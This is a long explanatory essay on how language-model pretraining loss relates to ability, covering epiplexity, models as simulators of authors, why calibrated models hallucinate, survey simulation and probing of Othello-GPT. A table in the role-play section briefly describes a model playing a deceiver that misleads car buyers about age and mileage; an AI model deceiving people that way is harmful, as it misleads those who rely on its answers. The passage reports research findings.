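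The gain per unit of loss also isn't constant. The score rose by about 0.9 points per 0.01 drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by about 3 points per 0.01 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. This would fit one of the limitations that Pachocki concedes, according to 杨. Nobody knows the entropy of the test text, and when the loss is close to it, a tiny reduction in loss may correspond to a large gain in ability.

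Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, but Kaplan warns that developers could game such limits or use more reinforcement learning instead.

### How much models improve at a fixed loss

Kaplan's pairs show that ability can change while loss stays the same, but they are selected examples. A regression on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, puts a number on the effect. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each model's base version on text newer than any of the training data, corrected it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the formula

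$$\text{score}=a-bL+ct,$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, $t$ is the release date of the post-trained model, and the score is its result on Epoch's index.

The fit accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. The coefficient $c$ is 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If the base versions of two models had the same loss, the model released a year later would score about 7 points higher, which is a third of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year in the same period, so improvement at a fixed loss was about half as fast as overall progress.

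The date coefficient covers everything that improved over time without lowering the loss. Better reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but training aimed at the benchmarks would have the same effect. The regression also can't show that falling loss caused the other half of the progress, because it can't separate loss from whatever else changed with it. Ivanov found that most changes to the method barely altered the result, though restricting the data to one company's models could change it more. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

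### Toby Ord's worry about the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether OpenAI's curve measures progress in pretraining. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, and a model trained on more code will predict code better, even if it has learned nothing new about chemistry or history. The recent steep fall in loss could partly reflect this change in training data. According to Mowshowitz, Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of this kind. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

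Ivanov checked the part of this concern that involves code. He calculated losses separately on web text, code and a mixture of other material, using three datasets for each. Models that did well on one group also did well on the others, and his 52 percent figure hardly changed with the choice of group. This suggests that code is generally a reasonable test text, but it doesn't settle what happened at OpenAI in 2026, because a single company could still have shifted its training towards the sort of code in its test set.

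The tokenizer is another possible source of error. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, and larger vocabularies usually cut a text into fewer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer divided the test code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.96 with the new tokenizer. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a clear improvement instead of a tiny one, and the curve would look flat partly because the tokenizer changed.

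A similar problem arises for any two models with different training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on public datasets from different years. They chose not to compare the models by loss on a fixed text, because the model whose training data most resembled that text would have had an unfair advantage.

### What an average over tokens can hide

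Even with the same tokenizer and a fair test text, the loss counts every token equally. Imagine a 1,000-token solution to a problem, in which five tokens contain the decisive steps and the other 995 are routine. These two invented improvements lower the average loss by the same amount:

| Improvement | Fall in average loss | Chance of getting all five steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive tokens go from a probability of 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.007 | Rises from 0.03% to 33% |
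| Routine tokens go from a probability of 0.700 to 0.705 | 0.007 | Stays at 0.03% |

The chance in the last column is calculated assuming that the probabilities are those the model gives each step when the earlier steps are right. The loss doesn't show which model has learned to solve the problem and which has become slightly better at layout and phrasing.

A low loss on the decisive tokens alone would be far more informative. If a model's most likely token is wrong, the right token has a probability of at most one half, which costs at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Among any set of answer tokens, the share for which the model's top choice is wrong therefore can't exceed the average loss on those tokens divided by $\ln 2$:

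$$\text{error rate}\le\frac{L_{\text{answer}}}{\ln 2}.$$

A loss of 0.07 on the answers to new problems would guarantee that at least 90 percent of the top choices were right. With an average loss of 0.76 over all tokens, the upper bound on the share of wrong top choices is above 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee at 0.07 applies only when the model predicts an answer after the text in the test set, such as someone else's correct working. A model that has to write its own working may make a mistake before it reaches the answer.

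A model can also have a very high loss while keeping almost all of its ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be excellent at mathematics.

### Epiplexity

The loss measures what the model failed to predict, not how much it had to learn to predict the rest. For a long list of coin tosses written as "heads" and "tails", the best possible loss is 0.69 per toss, and a trivial program achieves it. The same loss on OpenAI's code would fall within the range where Pachocki expects transformative new abilities.

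*From Entropy to Epiplexity* separates the two quantities for an observer with limited computing time. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, find the one that minimises the length of the program plus the expected length of the data encoded with it:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big]\Big\}.$$

This is the minimum description length principle with a time limit. The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, which is the amount of structure an observer with that limit can extract. The second term is what remains random to that observer. Coin tosses have a high second term and almost no epiplexity. Very repetitive code and simple colour gradients have little of either. A varied collection of working programs would have a lot of both.

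The time limit matters because a real model can't use structure that takes too long to find. A pseudorandom string, for example, is only noise to an observer with limited computing time. The earlier estimate of what a network has learned was the area between its loss curve and its final loss. By that estimate, a network trained on coin tosses would have learned almost nothing, because it would reach its final loss almost at once.

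Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned but doesn't identify that structure. For example, the rules of chess might take as many bits as the spelling of some language. According to the paper, high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task outside the training data.

### Whether lowering the loss raises ability

Developers lower the loss indirectly, by changing something such as the number of parameters or the training text, and the effect on ability depends on what they change. For example, a model that can read more preceding text compresses better, but this would not have helped on the benchmarks Huang and colleagues used, because the test questions all fit within 2,048 tokens. To control for this, they limited every model to 1,900 tokens.

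Ability can also rise without any fall in loss. Reinforcement learning has this effect, and a change of prompt can too, such as using the opening "Okay" with the Olmo 3 base model.

The direct way to test causation is to change one part of pretraining and hold the rest fixed. Patel and Han came close to this on a small scale. They paired publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with datasets from each of those years, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data helped as much as using 12 times the computing power, and better models and training methods helped as much as using 3.7 times the computing power. The experiment shows that pretraining choices affect ability. But Patel and Han could not compare losses fairly across datasets, so the experiment does not show whether the better data helped by lowering the loss on text in general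 or by teaching the particular skills the benchmarks test.

The causal claim is most plausible when a developer keeps the data, tokenizer and test text the same and increases only model size or training length. The larger or longer-trained model then learns more from the same mixture of data, so a falling loss is a good sign that abilities are growing, though developers still have to measure which ones grow and by how much.

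## Predicting a text by modelling whoever or whatever produced it

The loss doesn't show what a network has learned in order to predict better. One influential proposal is that the network learns to model the sources of text, such as the people who write it. On this view, a base model that continues a physics lecture has inferred what sort of lecturer is speaking, and sampling produces what such a lecturer might say next. The argument has four steps:

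1. Texts have causes that they don't state, such as an author's beliefs and aims.
2. Information about those causes makes the rest of a text easier to predict.
3. Training therefore produces networks that infer the causes.
4. Sampling from such a network acts out the source it has inferred.

### Texts and their hidden causes

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes the causes with a standard model of human action. An author has beliefs $B$ and desires $D$, which lead to an intention $I$ to communicate something, which leads to an utterance $U$. A corpus contains only the utterances, so the probability of a text is a sum over everything that could have led to it:

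$$p(U)=\sum_{B,D,I}p(B,D)\,p(I\mid B,D)\,p(U\mid I).$$

This has the same form as the document mixture described earlier, with an author's state of mind in place of the kind of document.

Much text has no author in this sense. Programs write server logs, and committee members rewrite each other's sentences. Andreas accepts this objection and calls the formula a simplification. The first step still holds if any process that produces text counts as a cause, including a thermometer whose readings go into a weather log.

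The producer of a text can also be another language model, since the web now contains a lot of machine-written text. Chopra (2026), in *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them*, tested whether a small Qwen3 base model could predict the much older GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote openings for 12 news items, and both models continued them. Qwen's continuations overlapped more with GPT-2's than with the articles Qwen wrote on its own. But for each item, both continuations started from the same unfinished sentence, which would make them overlap anyway.

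Chopra's second test avoids this problem. He added "Year: 20" to the end of each article, and Qwen filled in earlier years for GPT-2's articles than for its own, even when no article mentioned a year. The test had only 12 items, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that Qwen picks up traces of a text's origin.

### Whether inferring the author lowers the loss

Andreas built a small example, an invented encyclopedia, to show how authors can matter. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, including any contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article lists ten statements that its author believes.

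Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. A predictor that ignored the author would always give even odds on which set the next statement comes from. But an O author writes five A statements in a row only one time in 32, so after five of them the odds are 32 to 1 that the author is of type A. The next statement then has a 98.5 percent chance of coming from set A. When it does, the loss on that choice is 0.015, compared with 0.69 at even odds.

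Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles with no author labels. Of the articles it generated, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent a B author, and the rest only an O author. He then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activations, to identify the author from the network's state at the fifth token. It was right 98 percent of the time. If each token is one statement, that is about the highest accuracy possible, because a few O authors look like A or B authors at that point. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

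In a world this simple, there is no real difference between learning that A statements follow A statements and inferring the author. The two differ when a text expresses beliefs that rarely occur together in the corpus. Andreas's example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people have written this, so a plausible continuation seems to require some idea of what else such a person would believe. But a network might produce one from familiar phrases about evidence and animal minds, so a good continuation alone doesn't show what the network has inferred.

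### What training actually finds

The third step is the least secure, because the loss rewards accurate predictions regardless of how a network makes them. Andreas notes that attempts to learn hidden variables, such as the grammar of sentences, from unlabelled data have often converged on the wrong ones. Networks also do a fixed amount of computation per token, but working out how someone would pursue a goal can require an open-ended search.

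He gives an example of a failure from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already post-trained. After the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", the model wrote that it was her favourite food and that she always made it for the narrator as a child, which no author with a coherent memory would write.

However, there is evidence that networks trained on real text infer some things about authors. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without their star ratings. A single unit indicated with 92 percent accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative, and setting that unit to a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. So the network had learned one aspect of what reviewers intend, although many of its sentences were ungrammatical. Andreas concludes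 that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that models that learn to imitate authors can become more capable than those authors. Its example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right sees 8633 first and must factor it to predict the rest. Factoring is easy for small numbers, but much of the encryption on the internet relies on it being impractical for very large ones. Pseudorandom text followed by its seed, discussed earlier, is also hard to predict because the model sees the output before the input that produced it.

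Ordinary documents can also be harder to predict than to write, though in milder ways. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which even the scientists may not have been able to predict. Predicting which mistake a person will make can take more skill than making it. An author can also spend hours on a paragraph, while a base model gets one pass through its layers for each token.

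The prediction objective therefore has no ceiling at human ability, because predicting text better than any person can would lower the loss further. In *Simulators*, a 2022 essay that popularised the simulation view, the pseudonymous writer janus similarly argues that what a model can learn is limited by the structure of the world its texts describe, not by the most capable example among them.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the models' training task is "harder than being an actual human". One reader objected that this compares things of different types, because human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be no easier than predicting the internet perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who think that training on human text can't produce abilities humans lack. This narrower claim is sound, but it concerns what would lower the loss, not what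 networks learn. A network that can't factor large numbers has a high loss on tokens that require factoring them, and training lowers its loss on other tokens.

Such a network can also write worse text than its sources. If it generates a page of products, each followed by its factors, it will write a long number and then two numbers that don't multiply to it. The original author would rarely make that mistake, having started from the factors.

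### The simulator and its characters

The terms "predictor" and "simulator" apply to different things, although Yudkowsky concludes that GPT models are predictors and not simulators. The trained network is a predictor. janus uses "simulator" for the network together with a program that samples from it repeatedly, producing a text that unfolds in time, and "simulacra" for the people and processes that appear in the text. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam. The student's failure doesn't reveal a limit of physics, and a wrong answer in a sampled text may likewise show only what a particular character would say.

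Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the distinction to chatbots built on base models. They describe these chatbots as role-playing in conversation, but compare them to improvisers rather than actors who have studied a part. Many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. They call this a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over them.

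Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who has thought of a piano will reveal a piano however often anyone asks. They argue that a chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't commit to one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This would be expected if the model predicts over many possibilities. But any program that samples text could behave this way, so the game doesn't show that the possibilities are characters. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents characters.

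The best objection to the fourth step is that errors may accumulate during sampling, an argument that a reader of Yudkowsky's post attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Each sampled token may take the text slightly further from anything a person would write, and the model then predicts the next token from a text that includes its own mistakes. For example, if it writes in a chess analysis that the queen was captured when it wasn't, it continues from an impossible position. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error that could not be repaired, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a 37 percent chance of containing no such errors, and a text of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent.

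This calculation assumes that errors are permanent, but people notice and correct their mistakes in writing, so a model learns to predict corrections too. Models that reason at length now routinely correct their own mistakes, which shows that sampling doesn't inevitably break down. However, developers trained these models with reinforcement learning on the models' own output, so they are weaker evidence about base models, whose long samples do sometimes drift or repeat themselves.

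Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model only plays parts and has no goals of its own, so that it is "role-play all the way down". Pretraining gives this view some support, because it never scores a model's own continuations and so doesn't directly reward steering a conversation towards some outcome. Reinforcement learning does score them, and Shanahan and colleagues say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that much of the picture still holds after post-training. Whether or not the system has goals of its own, a character's actions can have real consequences if the system can send email or spend money.

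Role play also suggests a way to tell different kinds of falsehood apart:

| What the model is doing | Example from Shanahan and colleagues | What repeated sampling should show |
|---|---|---|
| Making something up | – | A different answer each time |
| Playing an honest character with wrong information | Naming France as football world champions after Argentina won in 2022 | The same wrong answer each time |
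| Playing a deceiver | Misleading one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage | Answers that depend on what the listener knows |

An example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) seems to belong in the first row. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

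### Calibration

If a base model reproduces the range of possible sources, its probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that they match how often things actually occur. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. In OpenAI's 2023 results on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options before reinforcement learning closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much worse afterwards.

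Pretraining tends to produce calibration because miscalibration leaves an easy way to lower the loss. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Let $p(A)$ be the share of real texts in that set and $\hat p(A)$ the share of the model's own samples in it. Now multiply the model's probability for every text in $A$ by a factor $s$ and rescale the total to 1. At $s=1$, the loss changes at the rate

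$$\frac{dL}{ds}=\hat p(A)-p(A).$$

If 60 percent of the model's samples but only 50 percent of real texts fall in $A$, the rate is 0.1, so making $s$ slightly smaller lowers the loss. Adjusting $s$ can stop lowering the loss only when the two shares are equal. This assumes that the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

Calibration is only weak evidence for the simulation view, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated without knowing anything about what causes rain. For a base model, calibration also means matching the corpus, including its errors, rather than the truth.

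### Why a calibrated model makes things up

A calibrated model would write falsehoods even if its training corpus contained no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Kalai and colleagues later extended the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about someone whose birthday appears only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, 20 percent, as the chance that the next such statement will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. The intuition is that if many things have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up yet. A calibrated model also has to give about 20 percent of its probability to statements about such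 people. It has no information about which dates are right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so almost all of that 20 percent goes to false statements.

The later proof turns the model into a checker. In half of the test cases the checker gets the real answer to a question, and in the other half a random wrong one. It accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. For birthdays, the model's rate of false statements then satisfies

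$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{check}}-\frac{2}{364}-\delta,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{check}}$ is the checker's error rate and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration, the gap between $\hat p(A)$ and $p(A)$ at that threshold. If the checker rejects every date for the unmentioned people, it wrongly rejects 20 percent of the real answers, which is 10 percent of all cases. If it accepts every date for them, it wrongly accepts 20 percent of the false answers, also 10 percent of all cases. Doubling this gives back the 20 percent.

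The full bound also allows for chance in which facts the corpus happens to contain. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $r$ the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the corpus, and $E$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{err}\ge r-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

For the 100 million birthday statements, the second and third terms are about 0.006 and 0.015, so at least 18 percent of the model's answers are false if it is perfectly calibrated. With 10,000 statements, the third term is 0.90, which is too large for the bound to guarantee any false answers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that developers could estimate from the training data how often a model will invent facts of a given type, because the main term is a simple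 count.

The theorem doesn't cover every kind of invention. Kalai and Vempala note that books and articles usually appear in many places, so there is no statistical reason for a model to make up titles, although models have been notorious for doing so. The theorem also doesn't apply to arithmetic, which follows rules. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one form of the 2023 bound has an error term that grows with the corpus, so the bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough. The paper then proves a stronger result about when some hallucination is unavoidable.

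The theorem also doesn't make falsehoods inevitable for finished chatbots. A program that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would predict text very badly. Post-training can move a model towards such answers, but this makes the model less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage admitting ignorance, because nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for it.

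The proof doesn't assume that the network models authors, so it doesn't support the simulation view in particular. But that view helps explain why the falsehoods sound so confident. Someone who writes an obituary has looked up the date of birth and rarely mentions not knowing it. A model that predicts obituaries well will therefore state a date just as confidently, even when it doesn't know the right one.

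### Common falsehoods and improbable truths

Other errors come from falsehoods that are common in the corpus. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions, including some about urban legends, whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. Larger models did worse than smaller ones when given an ordinary question-and-answer prompt. This makes sense if the larger models were better at predicting what people usually write.

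The simulation view also predicts that a model's answers will change when the prompt implies a different author. According to Andreas, accuracy rose from about 38 to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt had any information about the test questions, so the models must have been able to produce many true answers that they didn't give by default.

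The prompts also contained sample answers, though, so part of the effect may come from imitating them rather than from inferring a goal. Even with the best prompt, 42 percent of the answers were wrong, either because the models lacked the facts or because the prompt didn't elicit them. These figures are old, and Kalai and colleagues report that post-training has since reduced such misconceptions.

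Another prediction is that a model should do worse when the right answer is improbable text. McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with simple ciphers that shift each letter along the alphabet. The same steps decode every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 percent when it was an improbable one.

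Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. If the model's decoding is imperfect, the coded letters give it strong but not conclusive evidence:

$$p(\text{message}\mid\text{code})\propto p(\text{code}\mid\text{message})\,p(\text{message}).$$

Suppose the evidence favours the right message over a similar one by 100 to 1. If both are equally common as text, the right message is 100 times as likely. But if the similar one is 10,000 times as common, it is 100 times as likely as the right one. Combining the evidence with each message's frequency is a sensible way to lower the loss for a predictor that can't decode reliably.

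The result is harder to explain as role play, because a human codebreaker who applies the steps one by one should do about as well on an odd sentence as on an ordinary one. GPT-4's tendency to do better on ordinary sentences had also survived post-training. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found a weaker form of the same pattern in o1.

Written reasoning seems to help with tasks like this because it lets a model carry out steps that a single pass would have to skip. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

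### Simulating survey answers

Opinion surveys give a more direct test, because a faithful imitator should reproduce the whole range of people's answers, not only the most common one. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. They sampled 100 free-text answers per question and had another model match each answer to one of the survey's four options. They did this without describing the respondent, and again for each of six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes.

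The base models continued an interview in which the participant had just stated, for example, their political party. The post-trained models were told to answer as such a person. In a separate estimation task, the models directly stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average distance from the real answers, in steps along the scale of options. Lower is better, and always predicting 25 percent for each option scores 0.582.

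| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Estimates, base | Estimates, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

The base models' sampled answers were closer to the real ones in every comparison, while the post-trained models were usually better at stating the percentages. Measured by overlap of word pairs, the post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' answers were, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 to get more variety. The base models understated differences between groups, at about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models exaggerated them to about twice their real size, which suggests stereotyping.

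The base models were still not accurate. By a stricter measure that ignores how close a wrong option is, they beat the even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The model that matched answers to options agreed with a human annotator 74 percent of the time. The two kinds of model also had different prompts, which could account for part of the gap.

The advantage also depends on how researchers read out the answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models using the probabilities they gave to the option letters, a common shortcut. The base version was better at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the best results came at 8 billion. At 14 billion, the base model was hardly better than an even split. The researchers suspect that it had a stronger preference for particular positions in the list of options. The same model did well when it answered in words, so the shortcut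 may be the problem, but the result shows that a larger base model isn't automatically a better stand-in for people.

Evidence from psychology experiments supports the same conclusion on a much larger scale. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. They measured the probability that models assigned to each response. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison.

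The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but it has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. More predictable output doesn't fully explain the gap. If post-training only made a model's top choice more probable, that choice would match people's responses as often as before, but it matched them less often.

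One result counts against a simple version of the simulation view. If a model predicts people's behaviour by inferring who they are, a description of the participant should improve its predictions. Binz and colleagues began each transcript with an interview about the participant's age, nationality, education and so on. This made almost no difference to base or post-trained models, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, even in experiments where behaviour is known to change with age.

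The transcripts include the participant's earlier responses, so they may already contain most of the useful information, and nationality is a weak predictor of how someone will play a gambling task. Still, facts that should have helped in at least some experiments did not measurably improve the models' predictions. A persona description can thus shift a model's answers towards those of a group, as in the Pew survey, without improving its predictions of an individual.

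Post-training doesn't have to make models less like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model finetuned on an earlier collection of such transcripts. Finetuning improved its predictions of people's behaviour in new experiments by 0.28 standard deviations. Its training examples were records of what people did, so its objective still rewarded predicting people, whereas an assistant's training rewards giving good answers.

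## What it takes to show that a model has a model of the world

Most of the evidence about authors and survey respondents comes from the text models generate, and very different networks can generate the same text. Researchers have to examine a network's activations to learn what it represents. The clearest results come from small networks trained on artificial worlds, such as board games, where researchers know the true state at every step.

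### Three claims of increasing strength

Suppose a network predicts the next move of a game. Let $x$ be the moves so far, $\phi(x)$ the position on the board after them, and $h(x)$ the network's activations. The statement that the network has a model of the game can mean any of three things:

| Claim | Test | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The position can be read from the activations | Train a probe to compute $\phi(x)$ from $h(x)$ | Whether the network uses the position |
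| The network uses the position | Edit $h(x)$ to encode another position, and see whether the predictions change to match | Whether it does so reliably, or also relies on shortcuts |
| The network has a coherent model that carries over to new tasks | Compare different routes to the same position, and teach the network new tasks that depend only on the position | Whether the same holds for tasks nobody has tried |

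A world model usually means a representation of a domain's state that the network uses for its predictions, and this representation can be patchy. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. It defines a world model as a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. A network that has learned the world model should learn new tasks as if the answers depended only on the state.

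### Probes, control tasks and edits

Researchers train a probe on a network's activations while keeping the network fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations $h$ for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities, $p=\text{softmax}(Wh)$. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can combine the activations in ways that a weighted sum can't.

The list of moves in a game determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the position from activations that store only the moves. Its accuracy would then be high even though the network had not worked out the position.

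*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced a check for this. Suppose a probe labels words with their parts of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, it could get "walk" right just by memorising that this word goes with the label "verb". In the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, keep it the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

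$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

A probe that scores 95 percent on the real labels and 60 percent on random labels is better evidence about the network than one that scores 97 and 92. Hewitt and Liang found that, in part-of-speech labelling, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 percent on random labels, only 19.8 points lower than on real ones, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. If the activations identify the word, they contain everything needed to look up its label, random or not. Low selectivity therefore leaves open whether the probe or the network worked out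 the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Another common check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights.

Even a perfect probe shows only a correlation. To test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes, researchers edit the activations partway through the computation and run the later layers on the result. If the network uses that information, its predictions should change to fit the edited state. A general drop in accuracy would be weak evidence, because almost any large edit disrupts a network.

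### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap one or more lines of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change many squares, so a disc's colour depends on much of the game so far.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, and its training text contains nothing about the board, the colours or the rules. They trained one version on most of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

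After training on random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. It had not memorised the games. When Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

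They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent, while a nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7 percent. The same nonlinear probe had an error rate of 25.5 percent on an untrained network, so it could not work out the board from arbitrary activations. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a trained network stores the moves in a tidier form, from which the probe can more easily work out the board.

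The editing experiment is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues used the probe to find out how to change the activations $h$ so that they encoded a board $B'$ with one disc flipped. They moved $h$ in small steps that lowered the probe's loss on that board:

$$h\leftarrow h-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(h),B')}{\partial h}.$$

If the edited board had ten legal moves, the researchers compared these with the network's ten most probable moves and counted the mismatches. Across 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, so it must have used the edited squares to work out which moves were legal.

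Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered that linear probes had failed because of the labels. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

| Probe | What it distinguishes | Lowest error rate in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
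| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The players take turns, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. No fixed weighted sum can convert "mine" into a colour for both players, but a nonlinear probe can combine it with whose turn it is. The nonlinear probe was therefore probably computing part of the answer itself, though only this last step. Negative findings also need caution, since a linear probe can fail just because researchers trained it to predict the wrong feature.

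With the right labels, the model's representation of the board can be edited by simple addition. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors. The result also extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

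### A board built from local rules

Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't update the board after each move, as a person following a game does, because it would need one layer per move and a game can have 60 moves. It also can't look up the finished board from the previous move, because that board is only complete in a layer too late for the network to compute the current one from it.

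Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 concluded that the network probably uses a large collection of local rules. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often wrong, for instance when B4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. The rule applies only to those squares, so other neurons have to handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

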